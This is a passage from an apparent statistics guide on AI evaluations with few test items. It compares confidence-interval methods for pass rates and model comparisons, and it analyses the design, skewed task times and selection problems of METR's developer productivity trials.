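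Wilson's interval is a sensible default, but its coverage can fall below 95% for particular accuracies. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson and Beta intervals each cover the true accuracy in 92% of tests, and Clopper-Pearson does in 98%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* reports coverage as low as 89% for Wilson, with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. Agresti-Coull never fell below 92.5%. If a safety decision depends on the lower limit, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage is probably worth a slightly wider interval. The Beta method is most useful for analyses that go beyond a single pass rate, because it extends more easily to grouped questions and comparisons.

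### Simulations with 3 to 100 questions

Nobody knows the true accuracy of a real model, so coverage can only be measured by simulation. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. They computed intervals by each method, counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

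The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, about 77% with 10 and about 50% with 3. The paper shows coverage for the smaller sizes in graphs, so the last two figures come from a direct calculation. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all scores. A test of three questions therefore ends with all right or all wrong half the time, and the usual interval then has zero width.

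The bootstrap, a popular method, also did badly. It draws thousands of new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their averages as the interval. If all 20 results are passes, every new sample also consists of 20 passes, so the interval again has zero width.

Wilson's interval and the Beta interval stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sizes. The Beta interval was bound to do so, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In a fairer test, Bowyer and colleagues used accuracies concentrated around 0.5, or near the high or low end. The Beta intervals then erred on the side of caution by being too wide in small samples, but the problem faded as the number of questions grew.

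#### Grouped questions

All of these methods assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. For example, a reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and some passages are harder than others. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each group of questions its own accuracy, which varied around an overall accuracy. In small samples, the usual interval, a version of it with a standard correction for groups, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals all failed to reach the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close at every sample size.

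Pseudo-replication also occurs in pass-or-fail tests when questions are grouped. Suppose a test has 20 questions on 4 passages, and a model always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right. A score of 20 out of 20 then contains no more information than 4 out of 4, so Wilson's lower limit should be 0.51 instead of 0.84. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but a perfect score on grouped questions is still weaker evidence than Wilson's formula suggests.

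#### Two models

Bowyer and colleagues simulated two kinds of comparison between models. In the first, the two models' results are independent, as when they answer different questions. In small samples, the usual interval for the gap fell far short of its target coverage. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t improved coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful. An exact method based on Fisher's test, which compares the odds of success, was too cautious, and with 10 questions, 17% of its intervals were infinitely wide. The Bayesian intervals had good coverage at every sample size.

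The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better. If one model passes 20 of 20 questions and another passes 17, the probability that the first has the higher true accuracy is about 95%, based on the Beta distributions. A 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would still include zero, because it leaves out only 2.5% at each end.

In the second situation, both models answer the same questions, and Bowyer and colleagues simulated results that were correlated between the models, usually positively. Every non-Bayesian method they tried had much too low coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation. Here too, the simulation drew accuracies and correlations from the distributions that the method assumes, which largely explains its good coverage, so the method still needed a test on data that didn't come from those distributions.

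### Simulations with 15 to 100 questions

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations based on simulations of tests with up to 100 items.

Arawjo tested intervals for a single model's pass rate on synthetic and real data. The synthetic data had 12 fixed pass rates between 2% and 98%. Seven were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the usual interval does worst. For the real data, Arawjo drew small random subsets from models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true pass rate. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate.

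| One model's pass rate | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic data** | | | | | |
| Usual | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Beta | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| **Real benchmark data** | | | | | |
| Usual | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
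| Bootstrap | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Beta | 96.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

These averages include some poor results for individual pass rates. In the worst setting, the usual interval covered the true value 17% of the time, the Beta interval 81% and Wilson's 91%. The Beta interval can do this badly because a single failure may be enough to exclude the true pass rate. With 10 questions and a true pass rate of 98%, one failure gives an interval that stops just below 0.98, so the interval covers the true rate only when there are no failures, which an exact calculation puts at 82% of the time. This favours Wilson for tools that rarely fail. Arawjo also chose Wilson, but mainly for consistency with the package's other non-Bayesian methods.

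For continuous scores from 0 to 1, such as the text-similarity scores in the assurance-case study, Arawjo recommends a version of Student's t that first stretches the scale so that the confidence interval stays between 0 and 1. On synthetic data with 15 items, this interval contained the true mean 95.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ordinary Student's t. For differences between two models on the same items, the ordinary Student's t interval contained the true mean difference 94.9% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

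#### The warning against the bootstrap

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The job site Indeed recommended the bootstrap in a July 2026 engineering post, which advises running each input several times and resampling whole inputs, with all their runs, to avoid pseudo-replication. In Indeed's simulations with five runs per input, the intervals from this method contained the true accuracy between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time.

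The two sets of results are compatible. Indeed's simulations used 100 to 400 inputs and a single true accuracy of 70%, conditions in which the normal approximation works as well. At 200 inputs, bootstrap intervals covered the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and normal-approximation intervals 94.7%. The simulated inputs also barely differed in difficulty, so running each one five times gave almost as much information as using five times as many inputs. The post provides no evidence for using the bootstrap on 20 questions with a 95% pass rate.

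Arawjo overstates one point in writing that no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage for pass-or-fail comparisons on the same items, even with 100 items. That is true of the synthetic data, which include some extreme cases, but on subsets of real benchmarks the ordinary bootstrap reached 94.9% with 80 items and 95.5% with 100. It reached only 83.0% with 15 items, so the warning holds for the smallest tests.

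#### Bonett-Price for two models on the same questions

The interval that Arawjo prefers for such comparisons comes from Bonett and Price. Only questions on which the models disagree affect the gap between their pass rates. Let b be the number that only the first model passes and c the number that only the second passes. The method adds 1 to each of these counts and 2 to the number of questions, then applies the usual formula for a paired difference:

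d ± 1.96 × sqrt((B + C − d²)/(n + 2)), where B = (b + 1)/(n + 2), C = (c + 1)/(n + 2) and d = B − C

If one model passes all 20 questions and the other passes 17, then b = 3 and c = 0. The Bonett-Price interval for the gap in pass rates runs from −0.05 to 0.33, and the usual one runs from −0.01 to 0.31. The two intervals differ more when both models pass exactly the same questions. The usual interval then has zero width, as if it were certain that the models are equally good, while the Bonett-Price interval runs from −0.13 to 0.13.

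The next table shows coverage for the gap between two models on the same pass-or-fail items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method.

| Gap between two models | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic data** | | | | | |
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
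| **Real benchmark data** | | | | | |
| Bootstrap | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian paired | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett-Price | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Both methods are far better than the bootstrap, but Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price because its coverage never fell below 91.7% in any synthetic setting, while the Bayesian method's lowest figure was 89.0%. Bonett-Price also excluded zero less often when there was no real difference (1.2% of the time against 2.3%) and ran much faster, though both take only milliseconds. However, it detected real differences less often (20.4% of the time against 24.4%). Since both false-positive rates are well below the intended 5%, an evaluator who cares more about missing real differences could reasonably choose the Bayesian method.

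#### Eight prompts and twenty tickets

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, comparing eight candidate prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support messages into categories. All eight had been run on 120 messages, so Arawjo could draw 20 at random, thousands of times, and check the conclusion from each sample against the full set.

Someone who picked the prompt with the highest score on 20 messages would, 43% of the time, have picked a prompt worse than the best one. In the sample the paper prints, scores range from 7 to 13 out of 20, and the Wilson intervals for the lowest-scoring prompt (0.18 to 0.57) and the highest-scoring prompt (0.43 to 0.82) overlap.

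Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and if each pair gets a 95% interval, some of the intervals are likely to miss the true difference. A standard remedy, the Šidák correction, widens every interval to about 99.8% so that all 28 should contain their true differences 95% of the time. Even with that correction, at least one bootstrap interval missed in about 90% of draws. At least one Bonett-Price interval missed in only 0.6% of draws, but these intervals were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 messages, they ruled it out in 97%. Twenty messages were too few to choose among eight prompts, even with a valid method.

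### Whether to stop at fifteen

The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum. They tested their methods on as few as three questions and deliberately avoided naming a sample size at which the usual formula becomes safe, because that size depends too much on the situation.

Arawjo describes the limit of 15 as "loosely informed" by the simulations, in which it became hardest at about that size to control false positives without missing real differences. The other reason is that a method for correcting LLM judges' scores needs a sample of human ratings and works poorly when that sample is very small. Neither reason applies to a Wilson interval for a single pass rate, which the paper's appendix recommends from 10 items upwards.

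Wilson's lower limit for a perfect score rises gradually, with no abrupt change at 15 questions. It is 0.44 with 3 questions, 0.57 with 5, 0.72 with 10, 0.78 with 14 and 0.80 with 15. An interval from 0.44 to 1.00 is nearly useless for choosing a tool, but it shows how little three passes prove, which a reader may miss if given only "100%".

The case for a minimum is stronger than it appears from these numbers, though, because the good coverage Bowyer and colleagues report is an average over all accuracies from 0 to 1, and users mostly test tools they expect to do well. With three questions and a true accuracy of 95%, Wilson's interval contains the true value only 86% of the time, because even one failure puts its upper limit below 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time. For a single pass rate on fewer than 15 independent questions, an evaluator can therefore report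 the raw count with a Clopper-Pearson interval. A minimum makes more sense for comparisons, because tests this small rarely detect a difference unless it is enormous.

### Question choice and marking errors

The intervals so far account only for chance in which questions came up and how the model answered them. They rely on the questions being a random sample of the ones that matter and on the marks being correct. LangChain's benchmark shows how both assumptions can fail.

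According to *Typewriter*, LangChain's documentation for the test, the 20 strings vary in difficulty, measured by length. The overall pass rate depends on the mix of short and long strings, and LangChain did not draw the strings from a record of what users type. If a model typed every short string correctly but only 70% of long ones, it would average 85% on a test with equal numbers of each. A user with four long strings for every short one would see 76%.

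With 17 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval is 0.64 to 0.95, which is wide enough to include 76%, the figure the user cares about. With 425 passes out of 500, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.88, which excludes that figure. Adding more questions with the same mix narrows the interval but doesn't move it closer to the right answer. The evaluator would have to report short and long strings separately, or weight them to match the intended use.

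The choice of task matters even more than the choice of strings. LangChain considered its table look-up test the closest of the four to common applications. A small model, a version of Mistral 7B, could not reliably type more than one letter in sequence but did surprisingly well on a test of altered arithmetic, which seldom required several steps. An interval for one test does not measure performance on the others.

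Marking errors also shift the result. Suppose a marker accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to have 85%, and the interval would be centred on the wrong value however many questions there were. LangChain marked answers with an LLM, and its staff found that the LLM's judgments matched their own. For the typing tests, it also checked what was on the virtual paper. The two methods can disagree. In a sample run in the documentation, the paper correctly contained "abc", but the model's written reply was "abcabcabc". A marker who read only the reply would probably have failed it.

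Some failures came from the model providers' servers rather than the models. LangChain reported frequent internal server errors during the 26-tool test, along with a large drop in the scores of OpenAI's models. An evaluator choosing a service to use that week should count a server error as a failure, while one studying whether the model can use 26 tools should repeat the question. Each rule gives a different pass rate with its own valid interval, so the evaluator has to choose the rule before computing either. When an LLM does the marking, Arawjo's package can also use a sample of human marks to correct the estimate and widen the interval, though the quality of the correction depends on the quality of those marks.

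## Sixteen developers and skewed task times: the METR trials

An evaluator can measure how long people take to do their work with and without a tool, instead of marking the tool's output. These times need different summaries from marks or pass rates, because most tasks are short, a few are very long, and there is no upper limit.

The best-known evaluation of this kind is a randomised trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 open-source developers completed 246 tasks, and that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are long out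 of date, so the trial is useful here only for its design and analysis.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the list came before the coin flip, developers couldn't make AI look productive by splitting their work into smaller tasks. They reported their own working times, which averaged two hours a task.

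### Three averages of five task times

Suppose five tasks take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 60 minutes. This distribution is skewed, with most values bunched at the low end and a long tail at the high end. The mean is 16.4 minutes, although four of the five tasks take 7 minutes or less. The median is 6 minutes.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five times. The natural logarithms of the times (1.39, 1.61, 1.79, 1.95 and 4.09) average 2.17, and converting that back to minutes gives a geometric mean of about 8.7. The long task raises the geometric mean much less than the arithmetic mean, because 60 is ten times 6 but its logarithm is only 2.3 times as large.

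| Summary | All five tasks | Without the 60-minute task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.4 | 5.5 | How much time will many such tasks take in total? |
| Median | 6 | 5.5 | How long does a typical task take? |
| Geometric mean | 8.7 | 5.4 | By what ratio do times differ between two tools? |

A manager who budgets for 100 such tasks needs the mean, because the expected total is 100 × 16.4 = 1,640 minutes. Using the median would give 600 minutes, just over a third of that. A developer who wants to know whether the next task will probably be finished within ten minutes needs the median or, better, the five times themselves.

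The mean, median and geometric mean can lead to different conclusions about whether a tool helps. Suppose an assistant halves the four short times but makes the long task take 72 minutes instead of 60. The total rises from 82 minutes to 83, so the mean rises by about 1%. The median falls by half, from 6 to 3, and the geometric mean falls by 40%, from 8.7 to 5.2. All three figures are correct, but an employer who pays by the hour would save nothing, because the total time has not fallen.

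The geometric mean suits comparisons of speed because it averages logarithms, and the difference between the logarithms of two times depends only on their ratio: log(a) − log(b) = log(a/b). Cutting a task from 4 minutes to 2 changes the natural logarithm by −0.69, and so does cutting one from 60 to 30. Averaging such changes and converting back gives an average ratio. Ordinary percentage changes don't average properly. If one task takes half as long and another twice as long, the changes of −50% and +100% average to +25%, although the tool helped and harmed in equal proportion. The logarithmic changes, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero.

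#### Which average to use for a small sample

The median of a small sample is an imperfect estimate of the median of all such tasks. In 2010 Sauro and Lewis compared it with alternatives in simulations, using data from 61 tasks in large usability studies. The geometric mean estimated the centre of the population with, on average, 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. The median did better than trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, and Winsorized means, which replace those values with the nearest remaining ones.

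If the logarithms of the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the median of five times overestimates the true median by about 10% on average, and the geometric mean by about 7%. Both are too high because an error upwards on the log scale adds more minutes than an equal error downwards removes. The median is worse because it varies more from sample to sample. With 20 times, the median is only about 2% too high, so comparing the median of 5 tasks with one tool to the median of 20 with another would tend to show a difference of about 7% between equally fast tools.

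MeasuringU's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* therefore advises practitioners with small samples to report the geometric mean. This is reasonable if the logarithms of the times are roughly symmetrical. They are not in the five-task example, where the 60-minute task is far from the rest even on a log scale and the geometric mean of 8.7 minutes is higher than four of the five times. The advice also does not apply to the manager's question, which requires the arithmetic mean however skewed the times are.

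#### Outliers

Leaving out the 60-minute task cuts the mean by two thirds, from 16.4 to 5.5 minutes. Whether that is justified depends on why the task took so long. If the developer forgot to stop the timer at lunch, the time is an error and should be corrected or removed. If the assistant broke something that took 50 minutes to repair, it may be the most important result in the study. Dropping the task without saying so changes the claim from "tasks take 16 minutes on average" to "tasks take 5.5 minutes on average when nothing goes wrong".

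A common rule is to remove times more than three standard deviations above the mean. With ten or fewer values, this rule never removes anything, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For five values the limit is 1.79, which the 60-minute task reaches to two decimal places.

It is better to show every value, give the reason for any exclusion and report the result with and without the excluded values. The evaluator should also decide on exclusions without knowing which tool produced a time, because it is otherwise easy to excuse one tool's slow tasks and not the other's. In *About Time*, a practitioner who was in charge of usability testing methods at the software company SAP recalls sorting the times from smallest to largest and plotting them when data sets were too small for meaningful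 histograms. With five or 20 tasks, such a plot takes little more space than an average.

#### Scores at a ceiling and tasks that hit a time limit

Logarithms help with a long tail of high values, but many scores have a long tail of low values because good tools get close to the maximum. Suppose five users rate a tool 3, 9, 10, 10 and 10 out of 10. The mean is 8.4 and the median is 10. The gap between 3 and 9 is six times the gap between 9 and 10 on the original scale and about ten times on the log scale, so the transformation makes the skew worse. The geometric mean, 7.7, is even further from most of the scores than the mean is.

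No transformation can separate the three users who gave a 10, even if one liked the tool far more than the others did. A second tool that all three liked more would get the same scores from them. The evaluator can report that three of five scores reached the maximum and list the other two, but measuring the difference between two very good tools requires harder tasks or a scale with more room at the top.

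Time limits create a similar problem. If the evaluator stops every task after 30 minutes, the 60-minute task counts as 30, so the mean falls from 16.4 to 10.4 minutes and the geometric mean from 8.7 to 7.6. The median stays at 6, as it would with any limit above 6 minutes. The median and the number of unfinished tasks are therefore more reliable than either mean. Leaving out the unfinished tasks would be even worse, because they are the slowest.

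### From log times to 19% longer

Becker and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the developers' times with a regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several things at once:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. The forecast is how long the developer estimated, before the coin flip, that the task would take without AI, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast, so e^β is the ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it.

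The published interval of 2% to 39% implies a log-scale estimate of β of about 0.174, with a standard error of 0.079. Since e^0.174 is 1.19, the estimate corresponds to times 19% longer. The interval for β is 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.02 to 0.33, and exponentiating its ends gives 1.02 and 1.39. The published interval extends slightly further above 19% than below it because exponentiating stretches higher values more.

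Without the regression, the mean time was 34% longer with AI, rather than 19%. But the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Adjusting for this 9% difference reduces the slowdown to about 23% (1.34 / 1.09 = 1.23), so difficulty explains most of the gap between the two estimates. The rest may come from a few long tasks, which count for more in a ratio of means than in the regression.

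Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate the ratio of mean times, but their regression in effect compares geometric means. They note that the two ratios are equal if the random errors have the same distribution in both conditions. The distributions might differ if AI makes times less predictable, for example by saving a few minutes on most tasks and wasting an hour on some. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, with variance v₁ with AI and v₀ without it, the ratio of mean times is e^(β + (v₁ − v₀)/2), where e^β is the ratio of geometric means. With invented standard deviations of 0.7 with AI and 0.6 without it, a 19% increase in the geometric mean would be a 27% increase in the mean, so a log-scale result cannot be used for a budget without checking the spread.

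#### 246 tasks from 16 developers

The interval from 2% to 39% comes from a regression that adjusts for the forecasts and treats the 246 tasks as separate observations. Treating repeated runs as new systems would have been pseudo-replication in the assurance-case study. In METR's trial, the right unit of analysis depends on whether the claim is about the developers in the trial or about others.

The trial randomised each task separately, so the task is the natural unit for the claim that AI slowed down these 16 developers. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so general differences in speed between developers largely cancel. Generalising to other developers requires knowing how much the effect of AI varies from person to person, and the trial has only 16 observations of that. For this reason, CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise with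 the trial's data, suggests a hierarchical model, which allows for differences between developers as well as between tasks.

Becker and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not group the tasks by developer in their main analysis because they had not sampled the developers at random. METR found them through professional networks, online forums and messages to active contributors. Fifty-one people filled in an interest survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20, some of whom dropped out. When Becker and colleagues did group the tasks by developer, the confidence interval was similar. Resampling developers first and then tasks within each developer gave a somewhat wider one.

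Even a small widening of the confidence interval matters when its lower limit is 2%. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large number of independent units. For 16 developers, Student's t gives 2.13, and with the same standard error the interval would run from about 1% to 41%. The developers also contributed unequally. The five who did the most completed 112 of the 246 tasks, while one completed only two, one in each condition.

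A cruder method is to count each developer once. AI was associated with longer times for 12 of the 16. If AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. This method loses information by giving a developer with two tasks the same weight as one with 28, but it shows how much of the statistical strength comes from the number of tasks.

The evidence that developers misjudged the tools is much stronger than the evidence that the tools slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that AI would reduce their times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced them by 20%. A 20% reduction is a ratio of 0.80, which is about five standard errors below the measured ratio of 1.19 on the log scale. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) was sceptical of the trial's measurements but still concluded from it that even experts predict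 task times poorly and that people are too optimistic about gains from coding tools.

#### Robustness checks

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether the slowdown depended on one decision.

| Analysis | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | +19% |
| Ratio of mean times, without adjusting for difficulty | +34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomised by another method | +20% |
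| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times | +25% |
| Reported times for those same recorded tasks | +24% |
| Two extreme assumptions about 27 missing review times | +14% and +23% |
| Only developers who used comparable editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Only developers who finished all their assigned no-AI tasks | +42% |
| Only developers who finished all their assigned tasks | +21% |

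The sign is the same in every row, so it is unlikely that a single choice of method produced the result. The close match between recordings and reported times is also reassuring, because developers who like AI might have under-reported their time with it. But every row uses the same 16 developers or a subset of them. If those 16 were unusual, all the rows would be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among the rows is weak evidence about other developers.

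Recht would have preferred METR to release a three-column file listing the developer, condition and time, so that others could run their own checks. METR has since published the data from both trials.

The subgroup results are the least reliable. Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by the developer's experience with Cursor and found that times fell by roughly 25% in the group with more than 50 hours, which consisted of one developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had in fact used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks changed the group's estimated effect from a 25% reduction to about zero. Becker and colleagues had warned that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

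METR also warned against applying the main result to other settings. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less where possible, and one developer described the tasks as coming "from the small end" of normal work. METR (2025) later wrote about the risk of people concluding from the result that AI tools are not useful in general.

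### The second trial

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the returning and new developers.

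| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | As a ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 1.19 |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.82 |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.96 |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time. METR calls the result for the returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although that estimate had changed from 19% more time to 18% less. Ratios such as 1.19 and 0.82 avoid the confusion and are easy to convert to speed, since 18% less time means working 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as fast.

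Both intervals from the second trial include no effect. Combining the two groups on the log scale, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more. Results for the returning developers nevertheless seem to have changed since the first trial. Dividing their estimate of 0.82 by the first trial's 1.19 gives 0.69, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.95 if the two estimates were independent. They are not fully independent, because ten people contributed to both. The other six developers from the first trial did not return and, more importantly, developers and tasks were selected differently in the second trial.

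#### Who took part and what they submitted

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so more of them refused to take part. Those who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Developers who did join became more selective about tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they had withheld some because they did not want to risk a coin flip requiring them to work without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Such a task has a ratio of 0.1, far below the averages in the table.

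Randomisation does not help with this, because the choice comes before the coin flip. The flip makes the comparison fair among the tasks that developers submit, but it provides no information about the ones they keep back. The following example shows what happens as the number of tasks grows. Suppose AI cuts times by 5% on four tasks out of five and by 60% on the fifth, and developers submit only the first kind. Across all tasks the geometric mean falls by 20%. If the noise is the same as in METR's first trial, the typical intervals would be:

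| Tasks in the trial | Estimate | 95% interval | Includes the true −20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −5% | −27% to +24% | Yes |
| 800 | −5% | −13% to +3% | No |
| 8,000 | −5% | −8% to −2% | No |

As with the mix of short and long strings in LangChain's typing test, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Some other problems arose after the coin flip and can make the comparison unfair even among submitted tasks. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks would be too easy and AI would look less helpful than it was. Timing had also become harder, because developers who used agents (programs that work on a task by themselves for a while) often did something unrelated while they waited and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Some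 developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI for these developers, because the two main selection effects both remove people or tasks for which AI helps most. It is less clear in which direction the timing and quality problems bias the estimates. METR believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

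#### Estimating the missing tasks

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the published data, examined how large the selection effect might be. It found an overall time reduction of 6%, the same as the combined figure above. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. When the effect was allowed to vary by developer, the largest estimated individual reduction was 25%.

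TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones were like the most favourable cases in the data. This gave a reduction of about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a correction, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The share of missing tasks is a guess based on how many developers withheld tasks, not how many tasks they withheld. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it gave larger differences. And if developers withheld tasks with a ratio of 0.1, the missing cases are more extreme than anything TFD could observe. A credible range for the true effect would have to include values well beyond 20%, but how far beyond cannot be determined from the data.

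### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed several alternatives in February 2026. More people might accept working without AI if the experiments were shorter and better paid. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join. This design would also make the developer the unit of analysis, so 57 developers would provide 57 observations instead of 800.

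Researchers can also use records of normal work, which don't require anyone to give up AI. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to see whether they could provide an upper limit on productivity gains. The sample is large, but it comes from one organisation and includes no comparison with the same work done without AI.

In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made them 3 times as fast. The median estimate for value was that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the respondents were different people and value is not the same as speed.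 But the developers in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect on their own tasks, which is a good reason to doubt the size of self-reported gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

The latest experiment avoids both kinds of selection that spoiled the second trial. METR set the only task, so participants could not withhold any, and nobody had to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times.

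The figure compares two AI models, so it isn't comparable to the 19% or the 18%, which compare AI with no AI. It also applies to a single task. More participants would make the estimate for that script more precise, but measuring how much faster Fable 5 makes research in general would require more tasks.

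## Three tasks and a p-value: when to test and when to describe

Readers cannot tell from a p-value how many tasks it is based on. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well LLMs carry out statistical analyses. It includes 30 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling contests. These have no single right answer, so another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, scores the LLMs' reports on seven dimensions. To check that this judge could distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one, Zhu and colleagues ran two models on three of the problems and averaged each model's scores on each dimension across the three.

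| Dimension | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.517 | 0.333 | +0.184 |
| Modelling | 0.467 | 0.300 | +0.167 |
| Use of data | 0.500 | 0.300 | +0.200 |
| Analysis | 0.500 | 0.233 | +0.267 |
| Innovativeness | 0.250 | 0.100 | +0.150 |
| Practicality | 0.833 | 0.450 | +0.383 |
| Interpretation and bias | 0.850 | 0.667 | +0.183 |

Qwen3-235B was ahead on all seven dimensions, by 0.22 on average. Zhu and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the seven differences, got p = 0.016 and called the result statistically significant "despite the small sample size".

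### Seven dimensions or three tasks

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The smaller sum, W, is close to zero when nearly all the differences have the same sign, and here it is exactly zero. Seven signs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, all equally likely if the models were equally good. Only two of them, all plus and all minus, give W = 0, so p = 2/128 ≈ 0.016. This is the smallest p-value that seven pairs can give, however large the differences are.

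That calculation treats the seven dimensions as independent cases, which is pseudo-replication. The same judge scored the same few reports on all seven, and a complete, well-written report probably does well on most of them. The dimensions are also not a sample from a larger set, since Zhu and colleagues chose them because they wanted to measure those seven in particular.

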